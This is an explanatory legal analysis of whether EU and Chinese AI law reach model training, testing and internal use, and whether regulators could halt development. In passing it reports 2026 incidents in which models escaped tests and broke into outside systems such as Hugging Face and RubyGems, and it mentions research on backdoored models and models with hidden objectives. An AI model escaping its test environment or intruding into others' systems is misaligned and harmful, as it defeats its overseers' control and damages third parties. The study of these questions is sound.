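# Research and Pre-Market Exemptions in EU and Chinese AI Law and the Power to Halt AI Development

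## What the two laws exempt and what an order to halt would need

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it has applied since 2 August 2026, and the last rules take effect in August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. China's closest counterpart for chatbots and other software that generates text, images, audio or video is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in effect since 15 August 2023. Both laws regulate AI mainly when it reaches users. The EU law excludes research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market, and the Interim Measures apply only to services for the public.

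That leaves a long period in which a developer may already be running a very capable model on its own machines. In July 2026, models from the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company kept for internal use had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Could an authority in Brussels or Beijing have ordered the company to switch such a model off, or to stop the training run that produced it?

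Neither law contains an express power to stop a training run. In the EU, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) has had enforcement powers since August 2026, but these concern models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about what the Office can do about a model that has never been there. The Commission holds that the duties on makers of the most capable models start with the large pre-training run. If that is right, the duties cover much more of a model's development before release than the enforcement powers do. China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, so any power to halt training would have to come from other laws.

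### From training run to release

A large model begins with a training run, in which thousands of chips process text, images or code for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. Developers call the first and biggest stage pre-training, and they follow it with shorter rounds that shape the model's behaviour. They test intermediate versions during training and continue testing after release. Some tests measure ordinary skill, and others check whether a model can do things such as break into a computer network. Several tests of the second kind went wrong in 2026.

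Lawyers and AI researchers often call internal use "internal deployment". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the term to a provider that develops a model or system and makes it available within its own organisation. Internal deployment may come before a public release, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before the public got it, or it may be permanent. Uses range from helping the legal or personnel department to designing and training the next model, a use that Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning.

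Both laws clearly focus on the release of a model. A company can release a model by offering it through an app, selling access through a programming interface, or publishing the model itself for others to download.

These stages overlap in practice. A company can keep training a model while its engineers use it, and an engineer who gives it a real task may be testing it and working with it at the same time.

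The EU Act also has separate rules for models and for systems. A model is the trained core, meaning the numbers and the code that runs them. A system is a model combined with an interface and any tools the developer has attached, so that a person can operate it. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for keeping the two notions distinct. The European Commission's help desk for the Act explains that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, normally contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. So a company that lets a new model work on its own code with little supervision is running both a model and a system, and the legal position of each may differ.

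### Model M

A hypothetical model, Model M, makes the dates easier to follow. Its developer trains it for 90 days from 1 January on 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 operations a second, counting only arithmetic that goes into the training. Together the chips perform 4×10^19 operations a second, so over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) the run takes about 3.1×10^26 operations. This is about 31 times the 10^25 threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

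Training ends on 31 March. From 1 April the developer's staff use M inside the company, and on 1 October the company releases it to the public. That makes 273 days of existence before release, 183 of them in internal use, which is about as long as GPT-4 spent in-house. Testing goes on throughout. For the EU law, assume that the staff and the customers are in the Union; for the Chinese measures, assume that they are in mainland China. (A developer with its chips and its staff in California would raise a further question about territory.)

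### The EU wording

The two exemptions stand in the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, which sets the law's scope, and they work differently.

Article 2(6), the research exemption, excludes AI systems and models from the Act, along with their output, if they are "specifically developed and put into service" for science. Scientific research and development must be their "sole purpose". A protein model that a university builds and uses only for its own experiments clearly qualifies. The exemption applies to the system or model itself and can last as long as it exists. The words "specifically" and "sole" keep the exemption narrow, and a company that intends to sell its model would seem not to qualify.

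Article 2(8), the pre-market exemption, excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act, but only "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Other EU law still applies during that period. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A planned trial of diagnostic software in a hospital would be a natural example, much more so than an agent that gets out of a laboratory by accident.

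According to the European Commission's public summary, research, development and prototyping before a system or model comes out on the market are not subject to the Act. The summary omits Article 2(8)'s phrase "put into service", which matters most for internal use.

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available" of a system or a general-purpose model "on the Union market". Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A free chatbot therefore counts if a business offers it. For Model M, the date of placing on the market appears to be 1 October.

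Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as "the supply of an AI system for first use", either directly to a deployer (whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes) or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Own use" is the closest term in these definitions to internal use. Pistillo notes that the Act does not expressly state that internal models or systems fall within its scope, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 explicitly refers to a developer's internal use of its frontier models.

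Article 3(11) defines putting into service only for AI systems, so by that definition nobody can put a model on its own into service. Yet Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both use the phrase in sentences about "AI systems or AI models". The phrase could apply only to the systems in those sentences, or it could have a looser meaning there that also covers models. Several of the disputes about internal use stem from this ambiguity.

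The same distinction appears in the definition of a provider, the party that carries most of the duties. Under Article 3(3), a provider is someone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers whether they are based inside or outside the Union. Read literally, the definition does not yet cover a company that has only trained a model.

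Article 3(63) also excludes early models, through its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other products. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, divides the definition into four parts. The last part excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts the work of building a model, whereas this clause excludes the model itself from the definition. The Act's special duties for general-purpose models depend on that definition, so the clause bears directly on whether those duties can begin during training.

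The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended Articles 2 and 3 of the Act but left the exemptions and definitions quoted above unchanged. It altered provisions on product legislation and personal data, rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of smaller companies. Stakeholders have asked for more detailed clarification of how the research exemptions work in practice, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website.

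### The Chinese wording

Article 2 sets the scope of the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other authorities issued jointly. In China Law Translate's unofficial English version, the article applies the Measures to the "use of generative AI technologies to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions and similar bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering such services to the mainland public.

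The Chinese Measures differ from the EU text in two ways. First, their exclusion explicitly covers use as well as research and development, so a company that runs a model only for its own staff appears to be outside the Measures, without the doubt that "own use" creates in Europe. Second, whether the Measures apply depends on whether a service is offered. Article 22 defines the technology as models and related technologies, and a provider as anyone who uses it to offer generative services, including through programming interfaces. There is no separate regime for models that could apply earlier than the regime for services.

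Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to carry out pre-training lawfully, with data and foundation models from lawful sources. But a company becomes a provider by offering a service, so Model M's developer would not be answerable to the CAC for the data it used in January until it became a provider in October.

On a first reading, then, the texts divide Model M's calendar as follows.

| Stage of Model M | EU AI Act | Interim Measures |
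|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 January to 31 March | Outside, under Articles 2(8) and 3(63) | Outside: no public service |
| Testing before release | Outside, except testing in real-world conditions | Outside: no public service |
| Internal use, 1 April to 30 September | Unclear: "own use" may bring in the system; the model has not reached the market | Outside: Article 2 excludes use without a public service |
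| Release, from 1 October | Inside | Inside |

### What a halt order needs

In this report, a halt order is a binding order to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model. An order to keep a model off the market is not a halt order, because the developer could continue training the model and using it in-house.

To order a halt, an authority first needs a law that applies at the model's current stage. Halting Model M in February would require a law that covers training, and halting it in June would require one that covers internal use. The authority could also use a law that isn't about AI, such as a cybersecurity or data law, if its terms were broad enough.

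The authority must also know what is happening. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or serving an old one. Information may come from mandatory notifications, incident reports, inspections, formal questions or company announcements, but any of these can fail or come late. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Brussels later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report that the Act required. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient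 and sent formal requests for information.

An authority may be able to establish that a company is breaking a rule, and to fine it, without having the power to order it to stop development. According to Soares, the AI Office's new powers let it ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, or to limit its availability in the EU. Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, and both definitions assume that the system has entered the supply chain. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, and recall takes back or disables one that deployers already have. In February, Model M is in no supply chain and no deployer has it. The Chinese text has a similar limit, since the heaviest order that the Interim Measures themselves provide for is the suspension of a service, and M is not offered as a service until October.

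An authority can have one of these three things without the others. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The law would then apply in January, but that does not settle whether an authority could stop the run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no agreed view on what the AI Office may do about a model that has not yet left testing.

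Timing also limits what an order can halt. An authority that first hears of Model M on 20 March has eleven days to stop the training. If its order arrives on 1 April, the model is finished, and the authority can halt only the company's own use of it before release.

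## The view that EU law does not reach training, testing or internal use

On the narrowest reading of the AI Act, Model M's developer has no duties under it until the release on 1 October, because the Act does not cover training, testing or the six months in which staff work with M every day. The dispute predates the break-outs of 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that companies and lawyers were already asking whether the Act applies during development. The case for this reading is very strong for training, fairly strong for testing and much weaker for routine internal use.

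### The argument from the articles

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Because the same sentence covers both, the omission of "putting into service" for models looks deliberate, and a court would need a good reason to add it. A company that trains a model but gives nobody outside the company access to it has not placed it on the market, in the ordinary meaning of those words.

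The definition in Article 3(63) leads to the same result. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so M is not yet a "general-purpose AI model" in February. The developer could rely on this even if a court read the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8) narrowly. M's 3.1×10^26 operations do not change the result, because the 10^25 threshold identifies the most capable general-purpose models and applies only to models that already meet the definition.

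Article 2(8) exempts the work itself, which, under *Recital 25* of the EU AI Act, includes "product-oriented research, testing and development activity". In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) likewise suggest that the provision protects the internal research of commercial providers, who may experiment fairly freely as long as the product complies when they bring it to market.

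This reading is harder to defend for systems, because a company can put a system into service for its "own use". One answer is that a tool still under test is not yet in use for its intended purpose. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, a product is put into service when it is first used "by the end user for the purposes for which it was intended" (quoted in Pistillo). An engineer who probes M for weaknesses is not an end user in any normal sense, but an engineer who has M write production code from April to September probably is. Wernick and Meding accept that putting into service covers systems developed for in-house use, even though they would like the Act to protect researchers better.

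A defender of the narrow reading can concede that point without weakening the argument much. The Act's heavy duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, which Wernick and Meding say include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The Act also bans a few practices outright. A coding assistant used only by the developer's own engineers would normally be neither high-risk nor banned. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to models, so bringing the system under the Act does not by itself trigger that duty.

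### Recital 97 and "purely internal processes"

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports the narrow reading by stating that obligations for providers of general-purpose models "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". But the recital also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If M's coding assistant is in service from April, M itself could therefore count as placed on the market from then.

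The recital then limits this rule by exempting a provider's own model from the model obligations while the company uses it for "purely internal processes". These must not be "essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders, and they must not affect people's rights. A model that summarises the developer's supplier contracts would presumably qualify, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects the applicants' rights.

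Suppose that in June the developer uses M for its own AI research, having it write code and run experiments for a successor, Model N, which the company plans to sell the following year. Whether this work is "essential" depends a lot on how one reads "providing a product".

If "providing" means supplying a product that already exists, M's work on N is not essential. The company's customers in June are using an older model and would not notice if M were switched off. A model that screens each customer's requests for abuse is essential, because the service constantly depends on it.

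The phrase could also cover the work needed to create the product. The test would then be whether the company's staff could have produced N without M, at a bearable cost and in a reasonable time. They could if M only saves them some typing, but may well not if it designs most of the experiments and writes most of the code. Andrš points to developers' own statements that AI is heavily involved in their research, and Pistillo cites OpenAI's announced goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company that tells its investors it cannot keep up without its internal models would have trouble convincing the AI Office that those models are inessential.

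The first meaning fits the word "providing" better, and a developer could reasonably argue for it. But relying on this sentence becomes riskier as a company uses its models to do more of its research, and automated AI research is the internal use that most worries safety researchers.

Two other sentences in the recital complicate this argument. One describes the models outside the definition as those used before market placement "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". The word "sole" does not appear in Article 3(63). If it has legal effect, M might lose this protection as soon as the developer's legal department starts using it to draft contracts, and the developer would have to rely instead on the argument that it has not placed M on the market.

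The other comes directly after the sentence on internal processes. Under that sentence, the relevant duties should "always" apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, because of their potentially serious effects. That looks like an exception written for models such as M. A defender can reply that M cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk as long as Article 3(63) keeps it from being a general-purpose model at all. This reply is logically consistent, but it gives the word "always" little effect.

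The defender could also point out that recitals only help to interpret a law's articles and create no obligations of their own. But the sentence on internal processes is itself only in a recital, so the argument weakens both sides' favourite passages. It leaves the narrow reading resting on Articles 2 and 3, where it is strongest for models and weakest for systems. (Pistillo and Andrš both argue that internal use can bring a developer under the Act.)

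### Scannell on testing

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of the Irish AI Advisory Council, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He was responding to a question about the summer's incidents, in which models escaped from tests. He added that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped during development.

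The definitions support Scannell's second point, because a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone, let alone for its intended purpose.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't obviously support the argument that EU law covers these activities, because it too depends on the intended purpose. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, gives the example of a system that collects live data in a hospital without showing its results to anyone. That may count as real-world testing, while technical checks unrelated to the clinical purpose may remain part of development. Somebody has chosen to try the hospital system on real patients' data, but nobody makes such a choice when an agent escapes. However, MLex (2026) reports that it remains unclear how the exception would apply to an escape.

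The wording of Article 2(8) limits Scannell's argument. The exemption covers activity "prior to" market placement or putting into service, so if Model M's developer tests the released model again in November, it can no longer claim the exemption for those tests. The argument also addresses only development and testing, so it does not settle the status of an unreleased model that hundreds of employees use for ordinary work.

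Someone can accept the narrow reading of the Act and still want the Act changed. Scannell told MLex that the law clearly "is not enough to regulate frontier AI models", referring particularly to cybersecurity. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told the same outlet that lawmakers would have to update the law if the exemption were broad enough to cover models that break out of their tests.

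### Why lawmakers exempted research and development

The exemptions follow from the AI Act's design as a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a Brussels researcher, described it to Soares as "product legislation" built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) finds the same product-safety approach in the Council of Europe's AI convention and in the laws of South Korea and Vietnam.

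Product law of this kind applies once a product can hurt the people who buy or use it. A manufacturer may build a prototype kettle that boils dry and catches fire on the workbench, because the rules on kettles apply only when the company offers the kettle for sale. Until then, workplace and fire safety rules protect the people in the workshop. Article 2(8) works similarly, since other EU law continues to apply during research and development.

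The comparison depends on a prototype staying in the lab. Lagodinsky disputes this for advanced AI, arguing that the risk arises once the technology is available, even before a public launch. This is a serious objection to the policy but a much weaker argument about what the existing text means.

In Recital 25, the lawmakers justify the exemption by saying that the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. The exemption also makes practical sense, because developers throw away most of the versions they build. Full compliance paperwork for each one would be expensive and, as long as the versions stay inside the company, would protect nobody outside it.

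Under the same recital, apart from systems built only for science, "any other AI system" that may be used to conduct research and development "should remain subject" to the Act. A hospital laboratory that buys diagnostic software therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling its work research. A broad reading would also cover a system that Model M's developer uses to design Model N. But the word "remain" suggests a narrower reading, in which the sentence concerns only systems already under the Act. The narrower reading seems better, but it helps the developer only if its research system has not already entered service through "own use".

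### How the exemptions entered the Act

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. Nobody had reviewed its likely impact on academic research, according to Wernick and Meding, and critics faulted the early drafts for having no research exemptions.

The exemptions came from the Council, where member state governments negotiate. Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) records that a working party discussed the proposal on eight days between July and November. Slovenia then drew up a compromise text with two exclusions for research. Central European Times' *Progress report pushes EU’s AI Act forward* (2021) reported that member states wanted the law to exclude scientific research and development, along with national security and military matters.

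*Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reproduces the wording of the two proposed research exclusions. The first covered AI systems "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(6) now uses almost the same wording. The second exclusion covered research and development activity on AI systems only "in so far as such activity does not lead to or entail" placing a system on the market.

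The Czech presidency took over work on the Act in 2022 and produced further drafts. On 18 November 2022, the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the last draft to ministers for their 6 December meeting (Council of the EU, 2022). eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* confirms that the Council's position still excluded systems used only for research and development, along with their outputs. After negotiations with the Parliament, the Council presidency sent the ambassadors an analysis of the final compromise text on 26 January 2024.

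The change from the 2021 wording to the Act supports the narrow reading, at least for training. The earlier text might have denied protection to any research that led to a product, which describes nearly everything a commercial AI developer does. Article 2(8) of the Act protects research, testing and development until the product is placed on the market or put into service, even when the work's sole purpose is to create that product. For Model M, this turns a doubtful exemption for the training run into a fairly secure one.

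The comparison also suggests why the phrase "put into service" fits models so badly. The 2021 exclusions concerned only AI systems, while the final Act refers to "AI systems or AI models". The negotiators apparently added models to sentences written for systems without changing the verb. Slovenia's text also predates the release of ChatGPT by a year, which makes Scannell's remark to Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests plausible. A court would still have to decide how the wording applies to a case its drafters had not considered.

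### Researchers who find the exemptions too narrow

Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that the Act applies to researchers far more often than people in the field realise, mainly because researchers publish what they build. Some commentators, by contrast, think the Act largely does not apply to research.

A university group might train a face-recognition model, write a paper about it and upload the model to Hugging Face or GitHub. Major conferences encourage authors to share their code and models in this way. But in Wernick and Meding's analysis, the research exemption covers only putting a system or model into service, and an upload may count as placing it on the market even if the model is free. The group could argue that it has no "commercial activity", but this argument is weaker when a company is a partner in the project.

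If the upload does count, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, document their design choices and data, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Wernick and Meding put the maximum fines at €15 million for breaches of specific high-risk rules and €35 million for prohibited practices. They also fear that publishing one part of a project could bring all of it under the Act too early, even when the researchers intend to comply before any commercial launch.

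Under the narrow reading, therefore, the university group may take on duties by showing its work to others, while a company with a far more capable model avoids them for as long as it keeps the model to itself. Units at Google and Meta complicate this further because they do research much like a university's. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators would, in certain circumstances, count the work of a unit such as Google Health as scientific research.

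They propose changing the Act to give researchers more legal certainty, and they identify the lack of specific rules for publishing systems and models in the course of research as a serious problem. But they acknowledge that interpreting Articles 2(6) and 2(8) too generously would weaken companies' obligations.

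## The view that EU law already covers internal use

In a memorandum for Apollo Research, published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, Matteo Pistillo treats the status of internal use as an open question but thinks the better reading of the AI Act covers most of it. On that reading, the Act does not cover Model M's training run, but it applies to the developer from 1 April, when its staff start working with M, rather than from 1 October, when the public gets access.

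His argument has two stages, because the Act has separate rules for systems and for models. He first identifies four ways an internal system might come under the Act, all in Article 2(1). He then argues that when a system is covered, so is the model inside it. His case for systems is good, but the step from system to model is weaker. That step also matters more, because the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

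### Own use

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo points out that other EU product laws use the word to explain "making available", so a company that gives its staff access to a system has arguably supplied it. Pistillo adds that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between systems for customers and systems for staff, and that Article 2 excludes several things but does not expressly exclude internal use.

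The definition also requires an intended purpose, which is harder to establish for internal systems. That purpose comes from the provider's own documents, and a company may write very few for a tool that its own engineers will use. Pistillo answers that a provider who means to use a system in-house has given it an in-house purpose. That seems right for a coding assistant that hundreds of engineers use every day, but it is less convincing for a half-finished agent that a research team is trying out. A cautious developer could also write documentation that calls the system experimental, though a court would presumably look at what the staff actually did with it.

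This is the firmest of the four routes, and Wernick and Meding accept it too.

### A broad reading of the market

Pistillo also considers whether a company could place a system on the market just by using it. Market placement requires a commercial activity, but supplying a product for use is enough, even for free. The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context". A 2023 EU regulation on deforestation goes further and includes use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". If the same held for AI, a company would place a system on the market by letting its own staff use it.

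This reading is too broad, and Pistillo himself has doubts about it. Nearly everything an AI company does with its systems is business, so "putting into service" would add only the uses that have no business context. It is hard to believe that lawmakers wrote a separate trigger for those. He also points out that the definitions place own use "in the Union" but market use "on the Union market". An engineer in Paris who uses her employer's internal tool is certainly using it in the Union, but it is much less clear that she is using it on the Union market.

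He cites the Commission's guidelines in support, reporting that their examples of market placement include a general-purpose model "used for internal processes". The full entry in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers internal processes only if they are "essential for providing a product or service" to outsiders, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both conditions. The Commission therefore accepts that a company can place a model on the market even if no one outside the company uses it. This is a big concession to the broad view, but it covers only some internal uses and would exclude, for example, a model that summarises supplier contracts.

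The entry is an odd one in its list. The other eight examples all describe ways for outsiders to reach a model:

- a software library
- a programming interface
- a public repository
- a physical copy
- a cloud service
- a copy on a customer's own machines
- a web chatbot
- a mobile app

Each of the other eight examples also refers to a first time and to the Union market. The example about internal processes involves no outsider and no first supply, and it mentions the Union only to identify the people whose rights are relevant. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the final text, describes every example as tied to the Union or European market, but that is not quite true of the internal-processes example.

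The Commission seems to have taken the example from Recital 97, which exempts a provider's own model while the company uses it for inessential internal work that affects nobody's rights. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market whenever its internal use falls outside that exemption. This doesn't follow logically, because exempting some internal uses doesn't show that every other internal use counts as placing the model on the market. A court could still adopt the Commission's reading as the most sensible one, but it would need some other reason.

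The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission also wants each example assessed case by case. But it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation, so a developer who disagrees should expect to argue the point in court.

### Staff and output in the Union

Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the provider is. The definition of a deployer excludes only personal, non-professional use, so it covers a company's in-house use. Pistillo concludes that a developer could be the deployer of its own system, and that its staff perhaps could be too. His example is a foreign company whose employees in Europe use a coding agent that their colleagues built overseas. He adds that the Code of Practice, the voluntary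 code for general-purpose models, refers to models being "used" in the development of other models.

However, an engineer normally uses the company's tools under the company's authority, so the deployer is more likely to be the company or its European subsidiary. In addition, the Commission's separate guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which Pistillo quotes, define "use" broadly but as something that happens after a system has reached the market or gone into service. On that understanding, nobody can be a deployer until the provider has triggered the Act through one of those two events, so the deployer route adds little.

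Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Under Recital 12, output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company builds a highly capable system and uses it abroad to speed up AI research, then sends the results to its staff in Europe, who work with them. The Act applies if, for example, a researcher in Dublin runs an experiment designed by a system that never leaves California.

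One could extend his argument. If Model M writes the training code for Model N, and the company sells N in Europe, someone could claim that M's output is used in the Union. A court would probably find the link too remote, since many foreign AI tools would otherwise fall under European law because of something later made with their help.

None of the four routes covers a system that staff use abroad and whose output stays abroad. A developer could arrange this by closing its internal models to its European offices. The European Commission's guidelines already allow something similar between companies. If one firm supplies a model to another outside the Union, and the second firm brings it to Europe as part of a system, the first firm is normally the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union. Keeping output out of Europe is harder than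 blocking access, because code and research results circulate freely inside a company, though a developer with no staff in Europe would not have this difficulty.

### From the system to the model

If the argument covered only systems, it would change little for Model M, because its developer would have few duties for an in-house coding assistant. Pistillo therefore uses another sentence of Recital 97 to extend the argument from the system to the model.

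He first argues that developers' staff rarely use a bare model, since it can run experiments or change a company's code only as part of a system with access to tools, the code and computing power. His example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. According to the company, AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on.

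Under Recital 97, when a provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Model M meets this condition on 1 April, when the developer gives its engineers a coding assistant that contains M, six months before any customer sees it. A model that the company has not built into any system in service stays outside the Act until release.

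Defenders of the narrow reading emphasize that Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting a model into service. Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that lawmakers may have thought this unnecessary because the recital already covered the case. The European Commission's guidelines include the recital's sentence as a special case, in addition to their list of examples.

The obvious objection is that a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on the Court of Justice's judgment in case C-215/88 that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule". But he rejects the broader research exemption in Recital 109 because it would depart from Article 2(6). The recital would free people who develop *or* use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, whereas the article requires that they develop *and* use them solely for that purpose.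 His opponents can object to his reliance on Recital 97 on the same ground.

Much then depends on whether the recital explains the existing meaning of "placing on the market" or adds a new one. When a company sells a chatbot, the recital only explains the term, since the customer also gets the use of the model inside the chatbot. But when a company puts a system into service for its own staff, nobody outside the company receives anything, and the recital looks far more like an addition. This is the weakest point in the memorandum, and its case that EU law covers internal use depends on it.

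The wording of the sentence gives some support to each side. It ends with the duties for models, which "should continue to apply in addition to those for AI systems". "Continue" suggests that the model was on the market before its provider built it into anything. But a model already on the market would not need a rule that treats it as placed on the market.

The text is also somewhat circular. The sentence applies to a general-purpose AI model, and Article 3(63) excludes from that definition models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. So M must be a general-purpose model before the recital can treat it as placed on the market, but if the developer uses M only for research, M may have to be on the market before it can be a general-purpose model. This problem does not arise if the developer also uses M for ordinary office work such as drafting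 contracts, because that is not research. It is a real difficulty for a model that does only AI research.

Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, narrows his conclusion. It applies "in any case", and since almost every internal use runs through a system, it would have no effect if the Act covered every model in an internal system. A safer conclusion is that the Act covers a model in internal use when that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights, which is also roughly the Commission's position. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which may restore the wider conclusion for a model as large as M.

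Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems around them, it would cover in-house systems with weaker, specialised models but not the most capable ones, which companies tend to use only internally at first. That would be a strange result for a law about risk. But a court could treat the coding assistant as a system in service and still hold that M, as a model, has not reached the market.

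Andrš took up the same question in the legal publication Lawfare on 16 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Companies, Andrš writes, "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". Andrš links the question to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves entirely autonomously. This often happens through internal deployment, so a law that applied only after release could fail to cover it at all.

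On this view, a model is not exempt from the Act just because it is kept in-house. Using it for research might exempt it, but only if the model meets the conditions of the research exemption.

### Laboratory science and product research

Pistillo reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, taking the words "specifically" and "sole" literally. On his reading, science must be the only reason for both training and using the model, so a model that does research and also writes software for customers is not exempt.

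The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and protects it only until the resulting system or model goes into service or reaches the market. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which has a similar pair of categories.

Under REACH, scientific research means experiments, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes work at laboratory scale, with procedures that limit the exposure of people and the environment. For example, a laboratory might collect the waste and let only qualified staff handle the substance. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. A company that scales up a production process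 in a pilot plant is doing product-oriented research, whatever the qualifications of its staff.

Pistillo applies two tests from this, scale and purpose, to AI research. His clearest examples of science are "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. One team trained models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, applied safety training and then checked whether the trigger had survived. Another gave a model a secret objective to see whether auditors could uncover it. He also counts as science much of interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained models with a design similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal numbers to zero, which made the computations easier to disentangle. His examples also include a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute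 built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

He classes new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, and ways to get more work out of the chips, as product-oriented research. A commercial developer would mostly want this kind of work from an automated researcher. If the developer uses M over the summer to make N cheaper to train, that is product-oriented research, and the research exemption does not cover it.

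The analogy is weaker for intermediate cases. A tonne of solvent has no obvious equivalent in AI, and Pistillo admits that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Purpose is also hard to pin down. An AI system might devise a new way for machines to learn, which looks like basic science, and the company might build its next product on it six months later. The requirement of controlled conditions may be the most useful part to borrow. A developer whose model has just escaped from a test environment would struggle to show that the exposure was under control.

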